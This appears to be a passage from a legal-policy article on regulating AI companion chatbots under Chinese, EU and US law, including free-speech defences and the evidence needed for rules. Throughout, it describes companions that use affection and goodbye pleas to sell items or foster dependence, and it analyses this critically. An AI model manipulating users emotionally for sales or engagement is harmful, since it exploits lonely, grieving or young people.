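Five Chinese government agencies issued the final rules for AI companion services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that companies may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the problems that prompted the rules.

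### What EU law bans and what it may soon ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

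Serious psychological harm can count as significant harm under Article 5, which makes it broader than American unfairness law in one respect. But spending $9.99 on a ring is not significant harm. The ban would more clearly apply if a companion had talked a depressed user out of seeing her friends for months, though a regulator would still have to separate the chatbot's effect from that of her depression. Roeingh observes that the drafters did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind.

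The proposed KIDS Act would cover general chatbots as well as companions, so a company could not avoid it just by calling its product an assistant. But Roeingh asks how a company can test for a harm that may appear only over time. A laboratory may need a year to find out whether a 15-year-old has become dependent, whereas it can check a goodbye message in an afternoon.

For adults, the Digital Fairness Act would matter more. Its ban on deceptive design would cover interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers, and a breach would automatically be unfair, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The Commission could ban more designs without a new law. It is unclear whether a chatbot's message counts as part of an interface. A company could argue that the interface is only the buttons and screens around the message.

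A draft that leaked just before publication dealt with companions more directly, covering AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction, according to Eastmoney's Chinese news report *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the published proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would also let users turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If that applied to a companion, Dana could perhaps turn off Theo's pleas and still keep him as a companion.

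The proposal would also expand the definition of a vulnerable consumer, which in the current directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity. It would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment, wording that the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces to the existing rules on aggressive practices. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, but years of ordinary loneliness are less certain to. The Act would apply 12 months after it entered into force, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it.

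### Whether the law protects what a chatbot writes

An American company that faced a ban on emotional pressure would probably invoke free speech before Section 230, since its own model wrote Theo's plea and its own staff set the ring's price. If users write the characters on its site, the company could blame the user who made a character possessive, but that may not be enough because the statute treats anyone who helped develop the information, even in part, as its provider. In *N.Z. v. Fenix*, Section 230 also did not protect OnlyFans' own promises.

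Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*. It argued that the amendment protects a chatbot's words, much as it protects video games and films, and that users have a right to receive them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words from a language model should qualify.

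Her ruling left the question open, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide it in that case. Another judge could well disagree with her, because people choose the model's training and the character's personality, and users who read its replies are exercising some freedom of their own.

Even if the First Amendment covers chatbots, it gives less protection to commercial speech than to most other speech. A state can restrict a truthful sales pitch if it has a substantial interest in doing so and the restriction directly serves that interest without going further than necessary. Washington's rule on purchases is therefore easier to defend than its ban on romance, since Theo's request for a ring is a sales pitch, while a love scene that doesn't try to sell anything looks more like fiction.

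Lawyers' sales pitches are a useful comparison. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of a lawyer who had signed up an 18-year-old client in hospital after a car crash. The state did not have to prove that he had harmed her, because he was trained in persuasion and had approached her in private, while she was injured, and pressed for a quick decision. Theo also makes his request in private, at midnight, to someone who may be lonely.

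The Court has been more sceptical of such bans in other settings. In 1988 it protected lawyers' letters to people with legal problems, partly because the recipient can put a letter aside. In 1993 it struck down a Florida ban on accountants soliciting business clients in person, because the state had no evidence of harm and the clients were less easily pressured. A chatbot's messages appear on a screen and can be read like a letter, but the chatbot can answer each refusal, as the lawyer in the hospital could. A state would be wise to gather evidence about attached users before defending a ban that covers adults.

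### Vague words

A lawyer could easily recognise the practice at issue in *Ohralik*, but companion companies have more reason to complain that they cannot tell what the new laws forbid. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticised the bill's vague definitions and called for testable requirements based on concrete product features. This criticism fairly applies to "excessive praise", because the statute does not define how much praise is excessive, and a teenager who has just passed a difficult exam may deserve quite a lot.

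Ofcom heard similar complaints about its duty to vulnerable consumers. Action 4 Limited objected that everyone is vulnerable at some point, and Google said it could not assess each customer without serious risks to privacy. Ofcom replied that companies could consider the needs of groups rather than individuals, and had to deal only with foreseeable risks. That answer works well for AI companions, because a company can know that some of its users are grieving without assessing each one.

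Legislators can also write narrower rules, such as one that bars an app from offering a user anything for sale after she says she is leaving, until she starts a new conversation. A regulator could check compliance by sending 1,000 goodbyes from test accounts and counting the offers. A language model will sometimes generate an offer anyway, but the app could block the payment screen regardless of what the character wrote.

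### Respect for lonely adults

*A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that chatbot bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". An adult may reasonably resent a legislator deciding how affectionate her AI companion can be. Kay, who calls an AI character her husband, would probably not want the state to make him indifferent when she says goodnight. Human partners also complain when someone leaves, and novelists and filmmakers make people sad on purpose.

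This objection is strong against a ban on affection but much weaker against a ban on using affection to sell. Kay's husband could still say he will miss her. The company would lose only the chance to charge her at that moment. Adults who enjoy a jealous or clingy character could turn that behaviour on in the settings, as long as the company sold nothing that would calm the character down.

Broad rules could also make companions less useful. Washington's ban on prompting minors to return for emotional support might block a manipulative notification, but it might also block a kind message to a teenager who wrote about self-harm the night before. The law requires companies to detect self-harm and refer users to help, but it does not clearly allow a follow-up the next day. An exception for such messages would be sensible.

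An overnight ban, like Replika's removal of erotic role-play, could also hurt the people it was meant to protect. Regulators could give companies several months to change existing characters and require them to warn users first.

### Evidence of harm

Neither the farewell experiments nor Chen and Hiniker's interviews show how often emotional pressure harms adults who use companions for years. This gap matters more for stronger restrictions. A general ban on creating dependence would need evidence about how users' lives changed over many months, and about whether loneliness led to dependence or resulted from it.

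A rule about one kind of offer needs much less evidence. If a company has tested different goodbye messages, it already knows which one sells the most virtual rings, and its records would also show how many buyers asked for refunds. Companion companies often store every message alongside every payment, whereas phone-sex companies could measure the length of a call but usually had no record of what was said.

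A regulator could therefore require companies to keep the results of any test that links a character's emotional messages to spending or cancellations, and to hand them over on request. For most purposes the regulator would need only the totals, and it would see the most private conversations only if it asked for those too. Companies might avoid running such tests, but they would then know less about which messages make money when deciding which to keep.
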